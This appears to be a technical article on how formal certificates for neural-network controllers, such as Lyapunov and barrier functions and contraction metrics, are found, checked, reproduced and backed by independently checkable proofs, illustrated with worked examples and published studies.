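# Reproducibility and trustworthiness of formal guarantees for learning-enabled control systems

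## Learned controllers and the functions that certify them

A control system steers a physical process by feedback. Sensors measure the state of the process, a controller computes a command from the measurement, an actuator carries out the command, and the cycle repeats. Thermostats and autopilots work this way. Engineers call the physical process the plant, and the plant and controller together the closed loop, because each acts on the other.

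In a learning-enabled control system, at least one part of the controller is trained on data, usually as a neural network. Researchers increasingly publish such controllers with a certificate, a mathematical object, most often a function, whose validity implies that the closed loop stays safe or settles where it should. This is a much stronger claim than a good test record, and other people can in principle confirm it without having observed the training.

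### A trained network in the loop

Write x for the state, u for the command and x' for the rate at which the state changes. The plant is then an equation x' = f(x, u), and the controller is a function π that turns a state into a command. Putting u = π(x) into the plant equation gives the closed loop,

x' = f(x, π(x)),

which leaves nothing to choose: the starting state fixes the whole future. Dawson, Gao and Fan (2022), in *Safe Control with Learned Certificates*, a survey of the field, set the problem up in these terms. Other authors let time advance in steps, so that f gives the next state instead of a rate of change.

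Take a plant whose state is a single number:

x' = x + x³ + u

With no command the state runs away from 0, because any positive x has a positive rate of change and any negative x a negative one. Now add a neural network with two hidden units of the ReLU type. A ReLU passes a positive input through unchanged and turns a negative input into zero. The network computes

u = −2·ReLU(x) + 2·ReLU(−x).

Only one of the units is active at a time, and on either side of zero the result is u = −2x. The closed loop is therefore

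x' = −x + x³ = −x(1 − x²).

The state moves towards 0 if it starts between −1 and 1, and stays where it is if it starts at exactly −1 or 1. Beyond those points the cubic term dominates, and from x = 1.01 the state grows without bound in about two units of time.

Nobody can simplify a realistic network by hand like this. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino et al., 2026) describes learned controllers as hard to interpret, unreliable in conditions the training data did not cover, and vulnerable to adversarial inputs. So engineers test them, typically by simulating the closed loop from many starting states.

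Testing cannot cover every starting state because there are infinitely many. Suppose a tester of the small system draws a thousand starting states at random between −1.001 and 1.001 and lets each run continue for as long as it takes. More than a third of the time, all thousand runs will settle at 0, even though the range contains states from which the system blows up. A single failing run would have disproved the claim that every state in the range settles at 0, which is why Manganaris and colleagues can describe falsification, the deliberate search for a failure, as a problem that a non-exhaustive search can solve. A search that finds no failure proves nothing about the untested states. Statistical methods can bound the probability of failure for runs drawn in the same way, but such a bound is not a guarantee for every starting state.

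### Lyapunov functions

Verifying a system directly would mean reasoning over every possible trajectory. A certificate replaces this with a condition on individual points, which involves only the state and the direction in which the system moves from there. In *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026) give this as the reason for using certificates.

For stability the usual certificate is a Lyapunov function V, which assigns a number to each state. If the target state is 0, it has to satisfy three conditions over some region around the target:

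- V(0) = 0
- V(x) > 0 for every other x
- V'(x) = ∇V(x)·f(x, π(x)) < 0 for every other x

The expression in the last condition multiplies the slope of V by the motion of the closed loop, which gives the rate at which V changes as the system moves, without any simulation. Dawson and colleagues suggest thinking of V as a generalised energy, since a system that keeps losing energy must come to rest. If V' is only known to be zero or less, it follows only that a state starting close to the target stays close.

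For the small system V = x² will do. Its rate of change is

V' = 2x·x' = −2x²(1 − x²),

which is negative exactly when 0 < |x| < 1. Two lines of algebra have covered every state in that interval, including the ones that no tester would ever have drawn.

In systems with more than one state variable, a single step can lower V but take the state outside the region where the inequality has been verified, and the guarantee no longer applies there. Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026) address this problem for discrete-time systems in *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*. They verify that V decreases over a box, then surround the box with a ring wide enough to contain any state that leaves it in one step. Let c* be the smallest value of V in the ring. A state in the box with V below c* cannot step into the ring, because V would have to rise.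 It stays in the box, where V falls again, so the same argument applies at every later step. The certified region of attraction is therefore the part of the box where V is below c* (a "sublevel set" of V), which may be much smaller than the box. For the small system, the certified region is the whole box, the interval between −1 and 1.

### Barrier functions and contraction metrics

Safety is a different property from stability. A robot may never settle anywhere and still be safe as long as it never enters certain states. The certificate for this is a barrier function h, whose zero level separates the states the system can reach from the unsafe ones. In the sign convention of Dawson and colleagues, it satisfies

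- h(x) ≤ 0 for every starting state
- h(x) > 0 for every unsafe state
- h'(x) ≤ −α(h(x)) for every x in the region considered

where α is some strictly increasing function with α(0) = 0. On the boundary h is zero, so the last inequality makes h' zero or negative and the state cannot cross. Inside the safe set h may rise, but the permitted rate shrinks to nothing as the boundary gets closer.

Suppose a designer of the small system declares |x| ≥ 0.95 unsafe and guarantees that the state starts within |x| ≤ 0.5. The function h = x² − 0.81 then works as a barrier function, with α(h) = h, over all states up to |x| = 0.95. At the boundary, |x| = 0.9, its rate of change is about −0.31. This h is the earlier V minus a constant, and Dawson and colleagues point out that every Lyapunov function yields a family of barrier functions in this way. The reverse does not hold, because a barrier function does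 not guarantee that the state ever settles.

Sign conventions differ between authors. Wang and colleagues take h ≥ 0 as the safe side, which reverses all the inequalities, so anyone who rechecks a published barrier function first has to find out which convention it uses.

Finally, a contraction metric is a state-dependent measure of distance under which any two neighbouring trajectories approach each other exponentially fast. It can therefore certify that a system tracks a moving reference, as well as that it converges to a fixed point. *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* (2026) describes a way to train a contraction metric jointly with a neural controller. Contraction is more demanding than convergence. With ordinary distance as the metric, the small system contracts only where |x| is below about 0.58, even though every state up to 1 converges.

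### Reachable sets

Another way to establish safety is to compute which states the system can reach. The forward reachable set contains all states that the closed loop can enter within a given time from a given set of starting states. If it contains no unsafe states, the system is safe for that long. Manganaris and colleagues also describe the backward version, which computes which states could lead to the unsafe set.

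Tools can rarely compute the exact reachable set for a network in a nonlinear loop, so they compute a larger set that is sure to contain it. Suppose the state of the small system lies between 0.4 and 0.5. A tool that bounds the network separately finds a command between −1 and −0.8. The rest of the plant equation, x + x³, lies between 0.464 and 0.625. Adding the two ranges puts x' between −0.536 and −0.175, whereas the true range is −0.375 to −0.336. The computed range is about nine times too wide because the sum pairs the largest x in one term with the smallest x in the other. Manganaris and colleagues report that early tools, which combined network and plant bounds in much this way, had errors that compounded rapidly, and that later tools reduced the problem by approximating the network as a function of its input. The larger set can still be trusted when it misses the unsafe states, but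 the result is inconclusive when it touches them.

Reachability analysis also differs from a certificate function in its time horizon. A reachable-set computation normally runs forward for a fixed time, and its guarantee ends there. Lyapunov and barrier guarantees have no time limit, because an inequality that holds at every point of an invariant set holds there at all times. However, one form of reachability analysis, treated by Wang and colleagues, can also give a guarantee for unlimited time. It computes a value function over a finite horizon, and for many systems that function converges as the horizon grows.

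### Finding a certificate and checking one

The definitions give no method for finding V. For a linear plant with a linear controller, V can be found by solving a standard matrix equation. For other systems, Dawson and colleagues wrote in 2022, there had historically been no general, scalable method, and people designed certificates by hand with a good deal of intuition and luck. The neural approach makes V a network too and trains it, often together with the controller, by penalising violations of the conditions at many sampled states.

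When the penalty reaches zero, the conditions hold at the samples but may fail elsewhere. Take V = x² again, but claim it for |x| ≤ 1.1 and sample every 0.3 in both directions from zero. The samples 0, ±0.3, ±0.6 and ±0.9 all pass, so the training loss is zero, but the claim is false because V' is about +0.23 at x = 1.05. Dawson and colleagues therefore call zero loss only statistical evidence of validity.

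Ledesma Martin and Pauli show how much work the search can take even with two state variables. They first train the controller to imitate a classical linear one, since joint training from a random start often fails. Next they train V for that controller, then both together, searching throughout for states that violate the decrease condition and adding them to the training set. An optimisation solver then checks the region cell by cell, and training resumes if any cell fails. With an ordinary network as V, their inverted pendulum example took between five and six such rounds on average. The solver skips a small neighbourhood of the target, where the decrease is too close to zero for reliable numerics, so the result is weaker than convergence to the exact point.

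Checking a candidate is a narrower task than finding one, because the plant, controller, function and region are fixed and the checker only has to decide whether some inequalities hold. In *LLM2Cert*, Cao, Song and colleagues (2026) had a language model propose certificates, written as ordinary formulas, for 105 problems. They accepted a proposal only after automated solvers or a proof assistant had established every condition. As a rough indication of the difference, the full run took 2.5 hours and produced 81 verified certificates, while rechecking those 81 with the solvers alone took a quarter of an hour.

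But that recheck confirmed only 59. The other 22 all involved non-polynomial systems, and establishing them had required searching for a proof, which is itself a finding problem. Certificates that are neural networks tend to be even harder to check, and Dawson and colleagues note that the computation required by exact methods typically grows exponentially with the number of neurons. In complexity theory, a certificate can be verified efficiently, but Wang and colleagues state that their use of the term does not imply this. Checking is easier than finding in most cases, but no theorem guarantees it.

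The inequality V' < 0 is true or false of a particular controller and a particular V, however they were produced. They could come from careful optimisation, a guess or a language model prone to making things up. Where the check succeeds, trust therefore depends on the checker and on whether the plant equation describes the machine fairly well, rather than on the training process.

### Repeating a result and rechecking it

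*Artifact Review and Badging*, from the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), defines repeatability, reproducibility and replicability. A result is repeatable if the researchers who obtained it can reliably do so again. It is reproducible if an independent group can obtain it using the original researchers' artifacts, meaning their code and data, and replicable if an independent group can obtain it with artifacts developed entirely on its own. Older papers may use the last two terms the other way round, because ACM swapped their definitions for badges issued after May 15, 2020 (*New Changes to Badging Terminology*).

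The vocabulary of reproducibility comes from metrology, the science of measurement, as the superseded version 1.0 of ACM's *Artifact Review and Badging* acknowledges. It fits a certified controller awkwardly, because one might repeat at least three different things.

Ledesma Martin and Pauli repeated the training with five random seeds per design. For one type of certificate network on the pendulum, the certified region had an average area of 33.6 with a standard deviation of 21.7, and one of the five seeds produced no certificate within the 15-minute limit, which they counted as zero area. Their best design averaged 132.3 with a standard deviation of 11.2. Someone who reruns the code with a new seed should therefore expect a different controller with a different guarantee, and occasionally no guarantee. The exception was a baseline in which they fixed a quadratic V in advance and trained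 only the controller. All five of its runs certified the same initial region, with an area of 60.451.

Another is to repeat the verification by loading the saved controller and the saved V and running the original verifier again. This should return the same result, although a run that originally succeeded could fail on a slower machine by reaching the time limit. Repeating the verification catches a mislabelled file or a wrong setting, but not a bug in the verifier, since the same bug will be present in both runs.

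The third is to check the certificate independently, with a different program or by hand. This doesn't exactly match any of ACM's three terms, because the certificate is the authors' artifact and the checker is not. It is the only one of the three approaches that directly tests the claim "this controller is safe". A failure to repeat the training is evidence about the method, which matters to anyone who wants to build a second controller, but it doesn't invalidate a certificate that already passes.

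Independent checks have found discrepancies. Cao and colleagues rechecked 19 certificates that earlier methods had accepted under their own conditions, some of which tolerated small numerical errors or left out the neighbourhood of the target. When they applied the conditions without these relaxations, 11 certificates passed, four failed, and the solver could neither prove nor refute the other four. Cao and colleagues chose the test and were comparing rival methods with their own, but the certificates were the same in both checks and only the conditions differed.

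## What a certificate must contain for someone else to check it

A certified controller comes with a claim of the form "for every state in this region, this inequality holds". To check it, an outsider needs every object that the claim refers to. For the small system, they fit in seven lines:

- Controller: u = −2·ReLU(x) + 2·ReLU(−x)
- Plant: x' = x + x³ + u, in continuous time, with no disturbance
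- Certificate: V(x) = x²
- Region: 0.1 ≤ |x| ≤ 0.9
- Inequality: V'(x) ≤ −0.0038
- Arithmetic: exact decimals
- Check: one interval calculation on −2x²(1 − x²), by hand

For x between 0.1 and 0.9, x² lies between 0.01 and 0.81, and 1 − x² lies between 0.19 and 0.99. Their product is therefore at least 0.01 × 0.19 = 0.0019, so V' is at most −0.0038. The same bound holds for x between −0.9 and −0.1, because V' has the same value at x and −x. The bound is loose because x² and 1 − x² reach their smallest values at different x (the true maximum of V' is −0.0198, at x = 0.1), but it is enough to show that V' is negative.

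The region leaves out the neighbourhood of zero because V' is exactly zero at the target, so no correct upper bound over an interval containing the target can be negative, however fine the calculation. The earlier algebra avoids this problem, but a program that only computes bounds has to exclude a small ball around the target, as Ledesma Martin and Pauli did. With |x| < 0.1 excluded, the certificate shows that every state starting within 0.9 of the target enters the ball and stays there, but not that it converges to 0. It also shows that the state enters the ball within 211 units of time, because V has to fall by at most 0.8 at a rate of at least 0.0038. The actual time is about 3.

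Refuting a false claim takes much less. For the region extended to 1.1, the single state x = 1.05 is enough because V' there is about +0.226, which anyone can check with a calculator, without trusting any software.

### What changes when an item is missing

Changing the weight from −2 to −1.8 on both sides of zero changes V' at x = 0.9 to +0.016. A publication that gives the architecture and training recipe but no weight file therefore describes a family of controllers, and its claim may hold for only some of them. A checker needs the activation functions as well as the weights. Dawson and colleagues point out that most continuous-time theory assumes a continuously differentiable certificate, which a tanh network provides but a ReLU network does not.

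The check is just as sensitive to the plant equation. Replacing x³ with 1.3x³ makes V' at x = 0.9 equal to +0.086. In discrete time, the result also depends on the step length T. When Euler's method is used to approximate the small system, each step multiplies a state near 0 by about 1 − T, so V falls there only if T is below 2.

Real plants are also subject to disturbances that the plant equation leaves out, such as wind, which can be modelled by adding a term w to the right-hand side. As long as |w| stays below 0.099, V' remains negative over the whole region, but a constant w of 0.2 drives a state at 0.9 past 1 and off to infinity. The claim "robust to disturbances" therefore can't be checked without a stated bound on |w|, and a certificate that gives no bound covers only w = 0.

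Even an exactly stated region can mislead readers, because the guarantee covers a trajectory only while it stays inside. *Neurosymbolic Synthesis of Contraction Metrics with Certified Verification* (Preciado, 2026) certifies contraction for a system with two state variables over the square from −2 to 2. The contraction inequality holds at every point of the square, but a trajectory that starts at the corner (2, 2) leaves through the top side, and its guarantee ends there. For a longer guarantee, the author also has to identify a set within the region that trajectories cannot leave.

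Margins and tolerances can change what a check proves. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) gives a tutorial on the verifier α,β-CROWN, a program that decides whether a property holds for every input in a region. One of its simplified examples checks that V(next state) − 0.9·V(state) is below 10⁻⁶ throughout a box. The tolerance is needed because V cannot strictly decrease at the equilibrium. It also allows V to stop falling once it drops below about 10⁻⁵, so the check supports convergence to a tiny neighbourhood of the equilibrium. A reader who sees only the status "verified" would assume convergence to the equilibrium itself.

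The number format used in a check can change its result. At x = 1 − 10⁻⁹, V' is negative, but single precision, a common format for trained networks, rounds x to 1 and gives V' = 0. Double precision distinguishes x from 1 and gives about −4 × 10⁻⁹. An outsider whose result differs from the author's can't tell a mismatch of formats from a mistake unless the author states which format the check used and whether it treated the stored weights as exact numbers.

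The same certificate can pass or fail depending on the verifier's settings. Preciado trained small neural networks as contraction metrics from 20 random seeds and certified 13 of them on a grid of 8001 × 8001 points. Only one of those 13 passed on a grid of 2001 × 2001 points. The other 12 remain valid, because the coarser check requires a larger margin, but someone who reran them on the coarser grid without knowing this would report 12 failures. The verifier's version number also matters, because a later release may have fixed a bug that let a false claim through.

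### The loop that produces certificates

Many certificates come from a loop like Ledesma Martin and Pauli's, which alternates training and checking. The general method is known as counterexample-guided inductive synthesis. Edwards, Peruffo and Abate (2023), in *A General Framework for Verification and Control of Dynamical Models*, describe one such loop, built on their group's software tool Fossil. It runs as follows:

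1. The user supplies the plant equations, the property, and the sets it refers to, such as the starting states and the unsafe states.
2. A learner trains a controller network and a certificate network on a finite sample of states. Some certificate conditions apply only on a surface, which random samples would almost never hit, so the learner uses a thin band around it.
3. A translator turns both networks into formulas and rounds their coefficients to a chosen precision.
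4. A verifier searches the whole region for a state that violates any condition. If it proves that none exists, the loop ends.
5. If it finds one, the program scatters random points around it, follows the gradient towards worse violations, adds all these points to the sample and returns to step 2.

On the small system with the region extended to 1.1, step 4 might return x = 1.05. No other V can fix this, because states beyond 1 diverge, so the learner has to change the controller. If it switches to u = −2.5x, V' becomes −2x²(1.5 − x²), which is negative up to |x| = 1.22, and the next check succeeds, with the target handled separately as before.

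The rounding in step 3 happens before the check, so it does not compromise correctness, as Edwards and colleagues stress. But the proof applies only to the rounded formulas. An author who uploads the unrounded training file has published a different controller from the certified one, even if the two behave almost identically in simulation.

### Four ways to check the inequality

Edwards and colleagues use SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solvers for step 4. An SMT solver decides whether a logical formula about numbers has a solution. To prove that −2x² + 2x⁴ is negative for every x between 0.1 and 0.9, one asks the solver to find an x in that range where −2x² + 2x⁴ ≥ 0. If it returns "unsat", no such x exists and the claim is proven. Z3 handles polynomials, and dReal also handles sines, exponentials and the activation functions built from them.

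dReal's other answer needs care. The user chooses a precision δ, and "delta-sat" means that the formula has a solution after a loosening by δ. The original formula may have none. Suppose the region starts at 0.01 and δ is 0.001. The loosened question asks for V' ≥ −0.001, and x = 0.02 satisfies it with V' of about −0.0008. dReal may return this point as a counterexample although the claim is true. From 0.1 upwards V' never exceeds −0.0198, so even the loosened formula has no solution and the answer must be "unsat". Edwards and colleagues conclude that their loop may run forever on a valid candidate but that the certificates it does verify are correct. For an outsider, a delta-sat answer means little without the value of δ, and the way to settle it is to evaluate V' at the returned point. An "unsat" answer is a single word with no reasoning to inspect, unless the solver also writes a proof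 log. The outsider can rerun the query or give the same formula to a second solver.

Mixed-integer programming treats the check as an optimisation problem. It suits ReLU networks because each unit has only two modes. If the input z of a unit lies between l < 0 and u > 0, its output y satisfies

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u·b, y ≤ z − l·(1 − b), with b equal to 0 or 1.

Setting b = 1 forces y = z, and b = 0 forces y = 0. The solver looks for the state with the worst violation, and if its proven upper bound on the violation is negative, the inequality holds everywhere. The ranges l and u are part of the proof. If someone enters u = 1 for the unit that receives x, the constraints exclude every state above 1, and the solver misses the counterexample at 1.05 without reporting an error. Li and colleagues note that the method is limited to particular structures, such as relatively shallow piecewise-linear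 networks. The cubic term in the small system isn't piecewise linear, so an author would have to replace it with straight-line bounds and publish those too. The solver outputs the worst state it found, which anyone can substitute into the inequality, and an upper bound that depends on a search tree outsiders normally never see.

Bound propagation avoids exact solving by computing an upper bound on V' over the whole region. Where the bound is inconclusive, the program cuts the region into pieces and tries again (branch and bound). The expanded formula −2x² + 2x⁴ shows why cutting matters. Over 0.1 to 0.9, plain interval arithmetic gives an inconclusive upper bound of +1.29, although the factored version of the same function succeeded in one step. Five cuts in half produce six pieces, with ends at 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 0.8, 0.85 and 0.9, and the bound is negative on every piece. The largest of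 these bounds is −0.0038, coincidentally the same value as before.

α,β-CROWN works in this way but replaces the intervals with straight lines. It represents the controller, plant and certificate as one chain of elementary operations and encloses each operation between two linear functions. A ReLU whose input ranges from l < 0 to u > 0 lies above the line αz, for any slope α between 0 and 1, and below the line through (l, 0) and (u, u). Working backwards from the output, the verifier combines these lines into a single linear bound on the whole expression, and the minimum of a linear function over a box sits at a corner. The choice of α affects how tight the bound is, never whether it is valid. Because the lines keep track of which quantities depend on the same x, the bounds are much tighter than plain intervals, and a graphics processor can treat tens of thousands of boxes at once.

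α,β-CROWN usually searches for a counterexample by gradient descent, then tries one bound on the full box, then starts splitting the box into smaller ones. It reports "verified", "falsified" or, if the time limit expires, "unknown". An outsider who has only this status can check it only by rerunning the tool. The most useful thing an author could save is the final list of boxes with the linear bound for each. An outsider could then confirm that the boxes cover the region and recheck each bound without repeating the search.

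The fourth method evaluates the inequality on a grid and covers the gaps with a Lipschitz constant L, a limit on how fast V' can change with x. If every state lies within a distance τ of a grid point and V' is at most −Lτ at each grid point, then V' ≤ 0 everywhere, and V' < 0 if the grid values are strictly below −Lτ. On the small system, L = 2.24 is a valid limit for x between 0.1 and 0.9. With 51 evenly spaced points, τ is 0.008 and the required margin is 0.0179, so the worst grid value of −0.0198 passes. With 41 points, the required margin is 0.0224 and the check fails, even though the claim is still true. This check is the easiest to audit because anyone can recompute any of the values, but the 51 values prove the inequality only if the value of L is also proved.

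Preciado supplies such a proof by computing L from the metric's coefficients or, for the neural metrics, by interval arithmetic through the network. The program treats stored double-precision weights as exact, then rounds upper bounds up and lower bounds down, so rounding can make a valid metric fail but cannot let an invalid one pass. It records the parameters, bounds, outcomes and software build details for each run. The drawback is the size of the grid. Extrapolating from two dimensions, Preciado estimates that a grid of 250,000 points would grow to about 2.4 × 10¹¹ in four dimensions and 4.1 × 10¹⁷ in six, if the ratio of margin to L stays the same, which has not been tested.

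### Why two seeds can both be right

Different random seeds can produce different certificates that are all valid. The usual certificate conditions are strict inequalities, so a function that satisfies them with some margin still satisfies them after a small change to any weight. Valid certificates therefore fill regions of weight space, and the one that training reaches depends on its random start. For the small system, one run might end at V = x² and another at V = x⁴, for which V' = −4x⁴(1 − x²) is negative at the same states. More generally, Abate (2025) notes in *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* that several different sets of conditions, each with its own certificates, may establish the same property.

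Some valid certificates are easier to check than others. Preciado's program, using metrics built from polynomials, certified the square from −2 to 2 for 19 of 20 seeds. The estimated ratio of margin to L varied about ninefold across those 19 metrics, so some would need a grid roughly nine times finer in each direction than others. A constant metric, with 12 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, certifies the same contraction rate on the same square. Checking it only requires confirming that 14.4 × 1.2 = 17.28 exceeds (2x₁)², which is at most 16 when |x₁| ≤ 2. Preciado acknowledges that no learning was necessary for this benchmark.

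### A spacecraft that has to dock

*Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates* (Mandal, Amir and colleagues, 2024) is an early example that includes most of these elements. A 12-kilogram spacecraft moving in a plane must reach another spacecraft, using thrusters limited to 1 newton in each direction. Its speed must stay below 0.2 plus a small term that grows with the distance between them. The state consists of two position and two velocity components. The controller has two hidden layers of 20 ReLU units and the certificate has two of 30. Together they have roughly 1,700 weights and biases.

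The property is "reach while avoid": the spacecraft eventually docks and never enters an unsafe state on the way. The certificate V must be

- at most 1 at every starting state
- at least 1.00001 at every unsafe state
- lower by at least 10⁻⁷ after each step, from every state outside the docking zone where V is at most 1

A trajectory starts with V at or below 1, and V only falls until docking, so the trajectory can't reach an unsafe state. V also has a lower limit, so it can't keep falling forever, and the trajectory must eventually reach the docking zone.

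These margins are very thin. At a decrease of 10⁻⁷ per step, V could take ten million steps to fall by 1, while simulated controllers of similar size docked in 50 to 60 steps on average. Just above 1, neighbouring single-precision numbers are about 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ apart, which is more than the certified decrease. Mandal and colleagues trained for a larger decrease of 10⁻⁴ at the sampled states, but verified only the decrease of 10⁻⁷.

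They also changed the problem slightly to suit the verifier, Marabou, which they ran with the optimiser Gurobi. They replaced the speed limit with a stricter set of linear constraints, and the circular docking zone, 1 metre across, with a square with sides of 0.7 metres. An outsider can confirm that the square is a legitimate replacement because its corners are 0.495 metres from the centre, inside the circle.

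The standard method produced a verified certificate in one of 25 attempts, each limited to 12 hours, and that one was for the smallest starting region. Mandal and colleagues then fixed the value of V by hand in the docking zone and the unsafe set, and used the network's output everywhere else. With this "filter", all five attempts succeeded for starting positions up to 2 metres away along each axis, and training and verification together took 1.9 hours on average. At 3 metres two of five succeeded, and at 4 metres none did. The filter is part of the certificate, because the network alone may take any value in the docking zone and the unsafe set and can therefore fail the published conditions.

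To extend the guarantee, Mandal and colleagues chained certificates together, so that each controller steers the spacecraft into the region where the next one has a guarantee. Five controller-certificate pairs and a rule for switching between them covered starting positions up to 11 metres. They report a total time of just over 5.7 hours, but this adds up the fastest of five attempts at each stage. With an average final stage, the total is 7.7 hours. They published their code, which helps because it would be easy to make mistakes working from a written description of five linked pairs.

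Work in 2026 has extended this in two directions. Li and colleagues argue that SMT and mixed-integer methods scale poorly because they make little use of graphics processors, and they express stability, safety and contraction in a common form that one verifier can handle. Their check accepts a point if V lies above a chosen level, or if V decreases and the next state stays in the box. They use this check because requiring V to decrease over an entire box often fails even when a valid certificate exists. The publication must therefore also state the chosen level. Preciado's work is stricter about arithmetic but much smaller in scale, with two or three state variables, no controller to train, and a neural metric with six hidden units.

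### Proofs about a model

Dawson and colleagues describe certificates as concise proofs and as a trustworthy approach to learning for control. Abate, a co-author of the Fossil framework, makes the argument more explicit with the term "neural proofs". A neural proof consists of a proof rule and a certificate. The proof rule is a theorem that if a function with certain properties exists, the system behaves as required, and mathematicians only have to prove it once. The certificate is a particular function with those properties. Training uses only samples of the system's behaviour, while the SMT check uses the complete equations. An outside checker receives a finite list of numbers and inequalities, and whether the inequalities hold doesn't depend on who checks them, whereas an average score over test runs changes with the choice of runs.

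The certificate's inequalities are about a model, so they prove only that the controller is safe if the plant obeys the model's equations and the disturbances stay within the stated bounds. Other people can reproduce that proof even if a real machine doesn't match the model. Engineers have to measure whether a particular machine meets the conditions, and the certificate gives no protection if it doesn't. Abate's own claims are for "the models of interest", and he describes many real systems as only partly known, with imprecise parameters and AI components that engineers can observe only through their inputs and outputs. An SMT solver can't reason about a component whose equations nobody has written down.

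An author can bring some of this uncertainty inside the proof. Preciado considers a true plant that differs from the model by an unknown term, with size at most δ₀ and rate of change across the state space at most δ₁. The certificate remains valid if

μ₁δ₀ + 2bδ₁ < η,

where η is the verified margin, b an upper bound on the metric and μ₁ a bound on how fast the metric varies. A reader who has these three numbers can work out how wrong the model may be, which is another reason to publish margins. In Preciado's example η is 0.0386, and the certificate tolerates an error term of a particular shape up to a scale of 0.00224. At four times that scale the inequality still held at every point tested, so the formula is cautious. The harder number to obtain is δ₁. A model can fit every measurement closely and still have the wrong slope between them, so a bound on δ₁ requires some knowledge of the plant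 beyond the fitted data.

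## Proofs checked by an independent program

Anyone can confirm a counterexample with a calculator, but a verifier that reports only "unsat" (no counterexample exists) leaves outsiders with nothing to check. Verifiers are large programs that do long chains of floating-point arithmetic, and researchers had already found errors in several of them. In *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*, Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022) therefore modified Marabou, the verifier from the spacecraft example, to write a proof whenever it finds no counterexample. A much smaller program, the proof checker, goes through the proof without repeating the search.

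Proofs that a ReLU network has no counterexample may not always be short. Deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete, so a counterexample, once found, is always short and quick to confirm. If every true "no counterexample" answer also had a short proof, then NP would equal coNP, which is a major open question in complexity theory. Isac and colleagues note that short proofs may therefore not always be possible, and the proofs their method produces grow exponentially with the number of ReLU units in the worst case.

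### Refuting inequalities by adding them up

Suppose someone claims that two numbers x and y satisfy both

x + y ≤ 1 and 2x + 2y ≥ 3.

Doubling the first inequality gives 2x + 2y ≤ 2, which contradicts the second. The refutation consists only of the multipliers 2 and 1. Farkas' lemma guarantees that such multipliers exist whenever a set of linear inequalities has no solution. With thousands of inequalities, finding the multipliers can take a lot of computation, but checking them takes only multiplication and addition.

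Marabou's linear problems consist of equations with zero on the right-hand side, plus a lower and an upper bound for every variable. The checker uses the multipliers, which form a Farkas vector, to combine the equations into one. It then sets each variable to whichever of its bounds makes the left-hand side largest. If this maximum is negative, the left-hand side can never be zero, so the problem has no solution.

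Marabou produces these vectors with little extra computation. Its simplex algorithm, a standard method for linear problems, adds multiples of equations to one another, and the modified version records the multiples.

### The proof tree

A ReLU is linear only within each of its two modes, so Marabou splits the problem into cases when the linear part alone doesn't decide it. The proof is a tree with the same cases.

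The controller of the small system is enough to show how this works. Take the claim that u + 2x is below 0.1 for every x between −0.5 and 0.5 (it is in fact always zero). Write f₁ for ReLU(x), f₂ for ReLU(−x) and s for u + 2x. The controller then satisfies

2x − 2f₁ + 2f₂ − s = 0,

with f₁ and f₂ between 0 and 0.5, and a counterexample would need s ≥ 0.1. The linear part of the problem has a solution, x = 0, f₁ = 0, f₂ = 0.5 and s = 1, but it is spurious because ReLU(0) is not 0.5. So a split is necessary. A proof tree in Marabou's style could look like this:

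- Case A: x ≥ 0, so f₁ − x = 0. The input of the other unit, −x, is at most 0, and therefore f₂ ≤ 0. Adding the main equation and twice f₁ − x = 0 gives 2f₂ − s = 0. The left-hand side is at most 0 − 0.1 = −0.1, a contradiction.
- Case B: x ≤ 0, so f₁ = 0. Split again, on the other unit.
  - Case B1: the other unit is active, so f₂ + x = 0. Subtracting twice this from the main equation gives −2f₁ − s = 0. The left-hand side is at most −0.1.
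  - Case B2: the other unit is inactive, so f₂ = 0. The main equation already fails by itself, because 2x − 2f₁ + 2f₂ − s is at most −0.1.

Every leaf ends in a contradiction, so there is no counterexample. The Farkas vectors are (1, 2) in case A, (1, −2) in case B1 and a single 1 in case B2.

The step to f₂ ≤ 0 in case A is a bound lemma. It depends on the shape of the ReLU, so no combination of the equations could produce it. The proof stores a Farkas vector for the bound that the lemma starts from (−x ≤ 0) and the name of the rule that leads to the new bound. With this lemma, case A needs no second split. Real proofs contain many thousands of lemmas, because Marabou tightens bounds wherever it can to avoid splitting.

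The checker starts at the root by comparing the stored problem with the original query. As it moves down the tree, it confirms that each pair of branches represents the two modes of one ReLU, and it updates the equations and bounds. It accepts only lemmas that follow a rule from a fixed list. At each leaf it does the addition. None of these steps requires search or division.

Isac and colleagues tried the method on ACAS Xu, a family of 45 networks for aircraft collision avoidance that verification researchers often use as a benchmark. They checked four properties per network, which made 180 queries, and Marabou found no counterexample in 113 of them. The proofs for those 113 queries together had more than 1.46 million leaves. The checker rejected 77 leaves, in 16 of the queries. Isac and colleagues passed these leaves to the SMT solver cvc5, which confirmed within 20 seconds each that none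 had a solution. Marabou's answers were therefore right, but some of the evidence for them was wrong, probably because of rounding.

Writing the proofs added 5.7% to the running time on average, and checking them was usually much faster than the original run. The 5.7% probably understates the overhead somewhat. Isac and colleagues switched off the Marabou bound-tightening methods they had not yet adapted to proof production, and the figure doesn't appear to include the speed lost that way. They left Marabou's preprocessing on, but it runs before proof production begins, so if it altered the problem by mistake, the checker could approve a valid proof about the wrong problem.

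### From floating point to exact arithmetic

The first checker was a C++ program that used floating-point numbers, like the verifier it was checking. Rounding errors matter when a sum is close to zero. In double precision, 0.3 − 0.1 − 0.2 gives about −2.8 × 10⁻¹⁷ instead of zero, and a checker that only tests for a negative total would accept it as a contradiction.

In *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification*, Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2023) rewrote the checker in Imandra, which is both a programming language and a theorem prover. Imandra computes with numbers of unlimited precision and can prove theorems about the program that actually runs. This follows the tradition of proof-carrying code, in which a program comes with a proof of its properties that the recipient can check.

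Exact arithmetic slowed checking considerably. On five ACAS Xu proofs, the C++ checker took between 3 and 15 seconds, while the best complete version in Imandra took between 5 and 37 minutes, about 150 times as long. A faster mode took two to three times as long as C++ on four of the proofs and about 20 times as long on the fifth. But this mode accepts every bound lemma without checking it, and Desmartin and colleagues report that lemmas account for most of a proof's size and most of the checking, so I would not call a proof checked this way independently confirmed.

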